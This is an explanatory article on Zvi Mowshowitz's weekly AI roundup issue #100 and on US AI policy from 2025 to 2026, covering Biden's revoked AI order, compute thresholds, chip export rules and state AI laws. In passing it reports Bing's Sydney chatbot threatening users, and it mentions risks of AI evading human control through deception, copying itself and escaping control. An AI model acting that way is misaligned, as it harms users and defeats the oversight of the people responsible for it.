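# Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #100: Meet the New Boss" and US AI policy in January 2025

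## The post, the weekly series and the week of Trump's inauguration

*AI #100: Meet the New Boss* (2025) is the hundredth issue of a weekly roundup of AI news by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. He published it on 23 January 2025, three days after Donald Trump returned to the White House. By then Trump had revoked President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released r1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a private venture with plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres. A Biden rule on the export of AI chips, published a week before the handover, remained in place. Mowshowitz wrote the issue quickly during the change of administration, and he had strong views on where American AI policy should go.

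### Mowshowitz and his series

Mowshowitz played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and later worked as a trader. During the pandemic he wrote a weekly roundup on Covid-19, and his AI series adopted its format. Both appeared on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He also regularly appears on AI podcasts. In *Zvi's POV*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution that covered Trump's election, he returned to discuss six months of AI news.

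Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone, and he wants governments to regulate the companies that build them. But he is impatient with regulation on most other subjects. In #100 he imagines a cancer vaccine in 2035 that Americans can get only by flying abroad with $100,000, and he says he would make the trip. It is hard to guess his view of a policy from the party behind it.

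Mowshowitz started the series in February 2023 with *AI #1: Sydney and Bing*. Microsoft had just added a chatbot, also known as Sydney, to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot produced threats against users and a declaration of love to a New York Times reporter. Mowshowitz collected the transcripts, the press coverage and the theories about what had gone wrong. In his opening notes he called himself an amateur and said he wanted newcomers to be able to follow along. He ruled out most technical material and any speculation about the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work.

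By #100 he had dropped those exclusions. The post includes notes on the hidden structure of r1's written reasoning, several pages on when AGI might arrive, and a long section on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Regulation was also a later addition. The contents list of *AI #1* has no heading for government policy, though it already has "They Took Our Jobs!" and "Botpocalypse Soon?", which remained almost unchanged two years later.

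The series reached #100 in about a hundred weeks, from February 2023 to January 2025, so Mowshowitz had hardly missed a week. He did not use #100 to look back on the series, which he was still publishing in 2026.

### How an issue works

The contents list of #100 has 25 headings, each followed by a short gloss that is usually a joke. Fourteen also appear in the previous week's issue. Mowshowitz uses these recurring headings to sort the news by the kind of argument it belongs to. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects ordinary uses of present-day AI, such as filling in insurance forms after the California wildfires, and a companion section collects the failures. "The Quest for Sane Regulations" covers laws and government policy. "Rhetorical Innovation" covers the ways people argue about AI risk. Near the end, one section is for people who are worried about AI killing everyone and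 another is for people who are not. Mowshowitz adds other headings among these for the week's stories.

Within a section, Mowshowitz quotes at length, mostly from posts on X but also from newspapers and research papers, and then responds. In the regulation section of #100, for example, he quotes a poster on X who asserted that Trump's staff wrote most of the new executive orders partly with ChatGPT, and the legal journalist Mark Joseph Stern, who called the results slipshod. Mowshowitz grants that the errors sounded stupid, but points out that Trump had signed a great many orders and that he did not know how many such errors a batch of that size normally contains. He guesses that the drafts would have been worse without ChatGPT.

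Mowshowitz's method of comparing accounts works best when the facts are disputed and the parties are willing to talk. One long section of #100 concerns FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built to test AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which Epoch had not made clear to the mathematicians who wrote them. Epoch told Mowshowitz in a statement that it had given OpenAI about 200 of a planned 300 problems in early December 2024, and had then agreed to choose 50 of the rest for which OpenAI would see the questions but not the answers. He compares this statement with Epoch's apology, attacks by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the AI critic Gary Marcus, and the account of Daniel Litt, who wrote one of the problems and did not feel misled. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had no special plan.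 He supposed that it habitually imposed secrecy on its data suppliers and that Epoch had not bargained hard enough to prevent this.

The weekly deadline makes errors more likely, so an issue of the series is better evidence of what people were saying that week than of what happened. In AI #100, Mowshowitz reported that Reddit moderators were "heaven banning" trolls, which means moving them without their knowledge to a fake version of the site full of admiring bots. A reader commented that the X user Mowshowitz had linked to seemed to have made the story up. After publication, Mowshowitz also softened a claim about the investment returns of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz because someone gave him a good counterargument.

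### How much of the issue is about policy

The issue contains less about politics than its title suggests. "The Quest for Sane Regulations" takes up roughly 4 percent of the text, and the sections on FrontierMath and on jobs are each more than twice as long. Most of the rest covers new models, benchmarks, forecasts and alignment. The issue also covers a newspaper profile of a 28-year-old woman in love with a ChatGPT persona.

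The jobs section is fairly typical of the post. In it, Mowshowitz discusses an estimate by the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that AI will add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the coming decade, with a median of 0.68. He objects that the calculation covers only existing tasks and leaves out whatever AI might do to speed up the discovery of new ideas. Even for existing tasks, he thinks the estimate is too low, and he expects at least a full point a year from tools that already existed plus modest additions to them. He also responds to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had said he would worry more if AI made 30 percent of human labour obsolete than if it replaced all of it, since in the second case everyone would be in the same boat. Mowshowitz takes the opposite view. He argues that if AI did 30 percent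 of today's tasks for free and then stopped improving, society would be much richer and the displaced workers could move to the other 70 percent, whereas full replacement would leave them no other work to move to.

Mowshowitz also discusses federal policy outside its own section. He lists Trump's first actions in the opening paragraphs, and in a later section, "Cry Havoc", he attacks an advertisement that the data company Scale AI addressed to the new administration. Federal policy's small share of the post also reflects how he divides his work. He gives the biggest stories separate posts, as he did with r1 in *On DeepSeek's r1*, and leaves only additional notes for the roundup. He gives Stargate two sentences in #100, and in one of them he promises to cover it soon.

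### From Biden to Trump

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the federal agencies. It must rest on powers granted by the Constitution or an existing statute, but it needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it with a signature. A regulation, which an agency writes under a statute, is harder to undo because the agency normally has to go through rulemaking again. The difference matters for January 2025 because Biden left behind AI measures of both kinds.

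Trump had promised during his campaign to cancel Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office, and the Republican platform of July 2024 pledged to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation. Biden still issued two more AI measures in his last two weeks in office. Mowshowitz reviewed them a week before #100 in *AI #99: Farewell to Biden*, where he treated both as proposals that Trump could undo or modify.

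The first was another executive order, which called for at least three very large AI data centres to be built on federal land. Mowshowitz reports that the government was to announce the sites by the end of March 2025, choose the winning bids by the end of June and finish the permits by the end of the year. Construction would begin by 1 January 2026, and the centres would be running by the end of 2027 with enough new clean power to meet their needs. Their owners would have to help the government's AI Safety Institute evaluate the national security risks of any advanced models developed, run or stored there. They would also have to sell the government access to their models at market rates or better.

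He called the order an "everything bagel", a common phrase in American policy debate for a programme with so many secondary aims that the main one suffers. Officials were to protect local electricity and water prices, favour American-made semiconductors and win community approval, all on a schedule he found laughable even without these requirements. His more serious objection concerned the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires environmental review of federal projects and can delay them for years. As far as he could see, the order dealt with NEPA mainly by telling agencies to prioritise these permits and work quickly. He did not see how that could succeed, and added that if it did, the government should use the same plan everywhere.

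Biden's other measure, a chip export regulation known as the diffusion rule, sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. Mowshowitz viewed it more favorably than the first. He disliked its human rights conditions and its timing, so close to the end of a presidency, but he considered it a real attempt to keep the chips from China and thought Trump would probably leave it in place. He said he had low confidence in the details, as he refused to read the draft and relied on the research firm SemiAnalysis and the political scientist Henry Farrell.

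The handover itself took less than a week.

- Monday 20 January 2025: Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order. DeepSeek released r1 on the same day.
- Tuesday 21 January: OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared with Trump and the leaders of SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate at the White House. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*, reported on the venture the next day.
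- Thursday 23 January: Mowshowitz published #100. Trump signed an AI order of his own, which told officials to review the work done under Biden's order and to write a new action plan.
- Friday 24 January: The newsletter item Transformer's *Unravelling the Stargate spin* described the venture as mostly a continuation of plans that the press had already reported. Mowshowitz's own account, *Stargate AI-1*, also followed soon after #100.

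Mowshowitz does not discuss Trump's AI order in #100. His phrase "the new Trump Executive Orders" refers to the large batch Trump signed on taking office, which included the revocation of Biden's order and several measures to speed up energy projects. He judged the revocation before he had seen what Trump would replace Biden's order with.

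## Revoking Biden's AI order and the choice of what to regulate

Biden's AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Most of it sets tasks and deadlines for federal agencies. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidelines for testing AI systems, and the Department of Energy had to build tools to check whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Other parts dealt with the screening of synthetic DNA orders, the labelling of AI-generated content, civil rights and jobs. Mowshowitz thought the most important part was a short one that required private companies to tell the government about very large models.

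### The duty to report

The duty applied to any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

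Developers had to report any current or planned training, who held the finished model's weights (its learned parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. But they did not need permission to train or release a model, even if its test results were alarming.

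Biden left the Commerce Department to define which models the reporting duty covered. Until it did, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. At that peak, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations, though real training runs more slowly.

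Biden needed a statute to bind private companies, so he used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, objected that the act's traditional purpose was to boost production and secure tangible goods, and that Biden had stretched it to cover disclosure. The Commerce Department justified the reporting rule it proposed in the Federal Register (2024) by noting that the act explicitly allows the president to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. It argued that manufacturers were already building AI into military vehicles, sensors and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how reliable and secure the most advanced models were, and what an enemy might do with them. This is a reasonable defence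 of asking about cybersecurity, but it fits less naturally with the department's plan to also ask whether a model can copy itself.

### What revocation undid

Revoking an executive order cancels its instructions, but work that agencies have already completed stays in place until someone withdraws it. By January 2025, agencies had completed most of the work Biden's order required. The law firm Wiley, in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), noted that the Biden administration had reported meeting its goals under the order, apart from a few with 2025 deadlines. The finished work included two memoranda from the White House budget office on how agencies should use and buy AI, and both remained in place after the order was revoked on 20 January.

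The Commerce Department had not finished its reporting rule when Biden left office. A proposed rule has no legal force until the agency publishes a final version, so a new administration can end it by doing nothing. The September 2024 proposal would have required companies to notify the department every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a Georgetown University tracker of AI policy, still listed the rule as unfinished that November.

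Mowshowitz had seen several people claim that the reporting requirement was the one part that would not survive, since agencies had implemented everything else in some way. They were nearly right, but the department had already collected the information once, through a mandatory survey sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. Revocation removed the instruction to keep collecting it, though it did not erase the answers already given. The Defense Production Act is still law, so a later president could order another survey.

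Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January, in an order that cancelled a long list of Biden's measures at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* correctly attributes the revocation to that order, but the White House's own fact sheet attributes it to Trump's AI order of 23 January.

### How far compute measures capability

A compute threshold is useful only if the computation used to train a model indicates reasonably well what the model can do. DeepSeek's r1, released on the day of the revocation, is a good test of this. DeepSeek built r1 on an earlier model, V3, whose technical report gives the figures needed to estimate training compute.

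Developers train a language model on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about six operations: a multiplication and an addition to make the prediction, and about twice as much work again to calculate how the parameter should change. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. V3 uses only some of its parameters for any one token, so the relevant number is the 37 billion active ones. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

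6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about one thirtieth of the threshold. The further training that turned V3 into r1 adds to the total, but it would have to use about 29 times as much compute as the original run to reach the threshold.

DeepSeek described r1 as "on par" with OpenAI's technology, and Mowshowitz was already turning to it first for a large share of his queries. A threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered r1, one of the most capable models in the world, though being capable does not make it dangerous in the sense of Biden's order. Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. Before r1 existed, the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, had objected to computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024).

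The case for the threshold is that developers can estimate compute before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. Few small companies would cross the threshold by accident. Biden also meant it to be temporary and told the department to update it regularly. But lowering it would not have brought r1 under the proposed rule, which covered only American companies and people or organisations in the United States.

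### The argument over the repeal

Mowshowitz wrote that if the reporting requirement lapsed with the repeal, the country would need state-level action "that much more", and he would consider the case for leaving AI to the federal government "definitively tested and found incorrect". Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models, had made that case in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

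Mowshowitz does not explain in #100 why the threshold matters most, but one fairly clear reason is that the reporting duty gave officials a way to learn about a dangerous model before its release, while most of the order produced guidance that companies could ignore. The second half of his argument is weaker. The lapse of an unfinished rule shows that a president can easily drop a predecessor's policy, which is a good reason not to rely on executive orders, but it does not show that a law passed by Congress would fail.

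*President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House fact sheet for Trump's AI order, argued that Biden had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership, but it did not name any. The reporting duty is the obvious candidate, but the Commerce Department had estimated that at most 15 companies, all well-resourced, were over the thresholds, and that the rule would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. That is a trivial amount of work for companies of that size. Someone could still reasonably object that reporting was a first step towards licensing, or that it gave a president too much power without a vote in Congress.

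Some supporters of the repeal made the second objection. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the conservative group Americans for Prosperity, which called the order government overreach and praised Trump for respecting the limits of presidential emergency powers. Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, made the more common argument that most of AI's problems require faster innovation. He blamed the order on "AI doomers & decels" ("decels" is slang for people who want to slow the technology down).

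The critics mostly defended parts of the order that Mowshowitz hardly mentions. In MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order*, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed to the time agencies had spent on guidance for using AI while respecting people's safety and rights. She said this work largely matched Trump's own first-term priorities. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned against abolishing the AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for testing advanced models, without a replacement. The group feared this would leave a vacuum that harmed both industry and the public.

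Trump's staff reportedly used ChatGPT to write many of the new orders, which Mowshowitz said he was all for if they did a decent job. Their use of it matters little here, because revoking Biden's AI order took only an entry in a list of cancellations. Poor drafting could weaken an order that creates new duties and has to survive in court.

### Rules for models or rules for uses

The dispute over Biden's order involves a broader choice about what the government should regulate. Model-based regulation puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, whatever people do with them, while use-based regulation sets rules for particular applications, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants. Biden's order contained some of both. In #100, Mowshowitz attacks the use-based approach, which was one of the recommendations in Scale AI's newspaper advertisement, and gives it "a 0%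 chance of working".

Advocates of regulating AI's uses have a better case than Mowshowitz allows. Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked the Senate in May 2023 for "rules to govern the deployment of AI in specific use-cases" and said that Congress should not regulate the technology itself. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the theoretical argument, using the example of a fraudulent email. A model may draft the same text for it as for an honest marketing message. The harm lies in the link or attachment that the sender adds, which an email provider can see but the model's developer cannot. Biden's order makes a similar point about healthcare, finance and housing, fields "where mistakes by or misuse of AI could harm patients" or cost consumers money. Regulators already know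 these fields and have powers in them.

Mowshowitz's first premise is that the main danger comes from what a system can do. He is concerned with AI that is smarter than people and able to outcompete them, and he thinks that making it pass a test before it can practise medicine would not protect anyone. If people are worried only about unlicensed medicine or biased hiring, he is content for them to "use an EU-style approach". This concession shows how much his argument depends on the premise, which he does not defend in that passage. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is about a person misusing a tool. It is little help with a system that pursues harmful aims of its own, so the two sides are partly arguing about different dangers.

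The European comparison is also only partly right. The EU's AI Act imposes strict oversight on "high-risk" uses in areas such as healthcare and law enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* notes, but it also places duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers have extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

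His second premise is that limits on use cannot be enforced once a model is widely available, because people can always use it from their own computers. This is convincing for individuals, especially when a developer publishes the weights, since anyone can then run a copy. It is less convincing for hospitals, banks and large employers, which hold licences, keep records and can be sued. Regulating developers, as Mowshowitz's side favours, has the same gap unless other countries do likewise. DeepSeek published r1's weights from China, where American reporting duties could not apply, and Americans could download them the same day.

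The third premise is political. Mowshowitz expects sector-by-sector rules to attract every interest group that wants to keep AI out of its business, and to be especially good at preventing automation and productivity gains. He can consistently expect such rules to block useful systems but not dangerous ones, since a profession has a strong incentive to protect its own work and none to guard against a superintelligence. He gives no example in #100, though professional licensing makes the worry plausible. Model-based rules can attract lobbying too, most obviously from large developers who can afford compliance better than their rivals.

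### What followed

Trump's AI order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), takes up less than two pages. Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any work under Biden's order that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. He gave the budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda and his advisers 180 days to write the action plan.

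The resulting policies were milder than the administration's language. The budget office replaced the memoranda in April 2025 but kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" government uses of AI, which is use-based regulation of the government itself. The administration published its action plan on 23 July (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026, *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*). The AI Safety Institute survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department told it to focus on national security risks, voluntary agreements with developers and assessing foreign models, and to oppose foreign regulation that burdened American companies. The vacuum that Americans for Responsible Innovation had feared did not appear, although the centre could not require companies to submit models.

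The reporting rule did not return, so the condition in Mowshowitz's argument was met. Republicans in Congress then tried to prevent the state action he hoped for. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Later that year Congress left a similar provision out of its annual defence bill, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation*.

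Trump responded with an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in the Federal Register (2025). He argued that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, particularly start-ups. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he used indirect means:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
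- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and deny the states concerned part of their federal broadband funding. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* puts the sum at stake across all states at about $21 billion.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
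- Trump's advisers were to draft a bill for Congress, which would leave state rules on child safety and some other subjects alone.

Trump named only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to give false results. The law is use-based, covering AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. His complaint gives Mowshowitz's third premise some support, since the law did become a fight over what AI should be allowed to do in ordinary business. However, that fight was about bias rather than professions keeping out competitors. Lawyers doubted that the order would achieve much, and Morrison Foerster (2025) considered it uncertain how far the government could invalidate existing state laws on the grounds Trump proposed.

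States continued to regulate AI. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The trade publication The Paypers summarised the main duties in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers in California must publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, seven months after Trump's December order. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) highlights the law's annual independent audits, which begin in 2028 and are the first any state has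 required of these developers.

All three laws are model-based and rely mainly on disclosure. They fit Mowshowitz's view of where regulation should apply, but they are not yet evidence that such regulation prevents the dangers he has in mind.

The federal government also moved towards regulating models, but on a voluntary basis. In June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a category of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones belong in the category, so it avoids the weakness that r1 exposed in Biden's threshold. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump explicitly ruled out using the order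 to create a licensing requirement.

Members of Congress have since proposed going much further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December 2026.

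## Chip exports, energy and the Stargate announcement

On his first day back in office, Trump did not revoke Biden's diffusion rule, which limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, had issued the rule as a regulation, so he could not cancel it just by signing an order. BIS wrote it partly to fix its earlier controls on China.

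Those controls began in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the banned models but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies bought them in large numbers until BIS tightened the limits in 2023. Even then, they could order chips through countries such as Singapore or rent time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. The policy writer Dean Ball tells this history in *Diffusion Confusion*, the Hyperdimensional article that Mowshowitz responds to in #100.

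### How the diffusion rule worked

BIS sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and much of western Europe, could buy chips without limit. China, Russia, Iran and other adversaries still could not buy controlled chips. The remaining countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), formed a middle tier with caps on purchases. This tier included India, Israel, Brazil, Mexico and several NATO members.

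The caps applied to computing power, which BIS measures in units of total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-add operations per second × bit length of each operation

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, scores a little under 16,000. The main limits for the middle tier, converted into H100s, were as follows.

| Buyer | Limit |
|---|---|
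| One company making small purchases | About 1,700 a year, with no licence |
| All licensed buyers in a country together | About 50,000 from 2025 to 2027 |
| The same, if the government signed an agreement with the US | About 100,000 |
| One company with "national validated end user" status | 320,000 over two years |

Ball describes the national cap as annual, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* treats it as a limit on the total installed in a country. Faster chips use up an allowance sooner, and Ball guessed that 1,700 H100s would equal 340 to 850 of the newer B100s.

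Four government departments had to vote on each large order, and a tie meant rejection. A company could avoid this by becoming a validated end user, which required strict security and gave it an allowance separate from its country's. Companies based in the US or an allied country could apply for a broader status that let them build abroad as long as they kept at least 75 percent of their computing capacity in allied countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of their capacity in the US.

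BIS also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's AI order. If someone published the weights of a model trained with more operations than that, the threshold would rise to match it.

Besides keeping chips from China, the rule's aims included running the world's AI on American technology and "keeping frontier training at home", according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball concluded that in practice no middle-tier country could train a leading model under the rule.

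### Where Mowshowitz and Ball differed

Ball thought the rule was better than its predecessors because it closed real gaps, but he disliked how it had come about. BIS had written the better part of a thousand pages of chip rules in under three years, each set fixing problems with the last, and Congress had not voted on any of them. He compared the policy to Britain's attempt in the late 18th century to stop exports of its textile machinery, which ended with American manufacturers copying the machines and selling their own to the world. Still, he saw no easy way to reverse the policy, because China was already building its own chip industry and would not stop if the US relaxed its controls. He asked for better ideas and said he had none.

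Mowshowitz agreed with much of this in #100, especially that if the US was going to control chips, it should do so in a way that could work. He disagreed about how much had to go right for the rule to succeed. Ball thought the rule was based on the assumptions that high-end chips would stay scarce, that nobody would learn to train large models across many scattered sites, and that making models bigger would remain the main way to improve them. Henry Farrell made a similar list of bets in Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI*, including a bet that AGI would arrive soon. Mowshowitz had answered Farrell in *AI #99*, arguing that more computing power would be an advantage in almost any future, if only for running models longer on each problem. If he is right, the controls could be worthwhile even if several of these assumptions are partly wrong.

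They also disagreed about the harm to American chip companies. Mowshowitz thought Ball greatly overestimated it, since buyers would take every chip the industry could make and China was already trying hard to compete. This is convincing for the short term, because a cap on one country then frees chips for another. His argument is weaker against Brookings' claim that the caps would encourage countries to build computing systems without American chips. A government planning ten years ahead has reason to look for another supplier if Washington can limit its purchases, even if Nvidia has a long waiting list. Mowshowitz had himself called the risk of driving countries towards China a good argument against the rule.

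Mowshowitz had less sympathy for Nvidia. In *AI #99* he accused it of repeatedly designing chips that met the letter of the controls and of ignoring evasion by others. He thought a more cooperative company would have faced less pressure for rules like these. Ball thought it was unfair to blame Nvidia for obeying a badly drafted law.

Mowshowitz also wrote in #100 that Nvidia's official financial statement projected no substantive impact from the rule. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where he cross-posts the series, disputed this. The statement was an 8-K, a form American public companies use to announce events between regular reports. The reader believed that an 8-K did not have to state the financial effect, so investors would have to wait for Nvidia's quarterly and annual reports, and that filing one at all suggested Nvidia considered the rule significant. The reader's caution seems right.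 Nvidia had also publicly attacked the rule, which suggests the company expected it to matter, though a company may fight a rule that threatens its future growth more than its current sales. The later reports could not show who was right, because the rule's main requirements never took effect.

### What replaced the rule

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as the main reasons the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries placed in the second tier. Mowshowitz had wrongly expected Trump to keep the rule.

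But the press release did not remove the regulation. BIS did so 18 months later, and in the meantime exporters were unsure which parts still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance on one of these parts, which required a licence for advanced chips if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, even if the buyer itself was elsewhere. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) describe the guidance on a blog of the law firm Holland & Knight.

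The formal replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights, and added two requirements of its own:

- Exporters need a licence for chips bound for any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s.
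- They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with an American headquarters.

Trump therefore dropped the worldwide caps but returned to the problem that had led Biden's officials to write them. SemiAnalysis had predicted that Malaysia and Singapore would lose most from Biden's rule, because the Chinese company ByteDance was the customer for many of their data centres. Both countries are also on Trump's list. Ball's prediction that rules would lead to more rules has held up well.

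### Chip sales to China

Trump changed his policy on direct chip sales to China several times. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that his administration halted exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the controls, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Later that year Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200. The chips would pass through the US on the way so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. Mowshowitz had predicted in *AI #99* that Trump would enjoy lifting chip restrictions in return for deals. The prediction was about middle-tier countries, but the H200 arrangement fits it too.

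BIS set out the licence conditions in the Federal Register (2026) that January. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the US, and an independent laboratory had to check every shipment. In July, the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

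By then, exporting the chips to China required permission from both the American and Chinese governments. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had American approval for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. James thought the chips had come too late for Nvidia to win back the market from Chinese manufacturers.

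Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 and then stopped, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports. Then-interim chief executive Colette Kress announced the halt on 17 November, the day after BIS released its new rule. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, had helped arrange the H200 sales and long argued against giving up the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

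### Permits for power

Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and Mowshowitz welcomed Trump's first orders on energy. On 20 January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use their emergency powers to speed up energy projects. His definition of energy included oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and geothermal heat, but not wind or solar. In a second order, *Unleashing American Energy*, he told the White House's environmental council to propose withdrawing the regulations that guided agencies' environmental reviews under NEPA.

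Mowshowitz described the orders as exempting power plants and transmission lines from NEPA. This overstates what Trump could do, because a president cannot suspend a statute. A president can tell agencies to use emergency procedures, shorten their reviews or add to the list of routine projects that need no detailed study. Biden had asked for additions to the same list in his data-centre order, which Mowshowitz expected to achieve little. The two presidents differed mostly in how far they were willing to go. Biden had attached many other aims to his order, while Trump put energy production ahead of most of them. In July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's data-centre order and issued his own on faster permits.

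NEPA also matters less to some data centres than this debate suggests, because it applies when a federal agency must decide on something, such as a permit, a grant or the use of federal land. A company building on private land with its own money may not need a review, although the power lines and pipelines that serve the site sometimes do.

### Stargate's money

OpenAI announced Stargate as a new company that would build data centres in the United States for OpenAI. Its first investors were the Japanese investment group SoftBank, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, was chairman. The main technology partners were Arm, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and OpenAI. Mowshowitz goes through the announcement almost line by line in *Stargate AI-1*.

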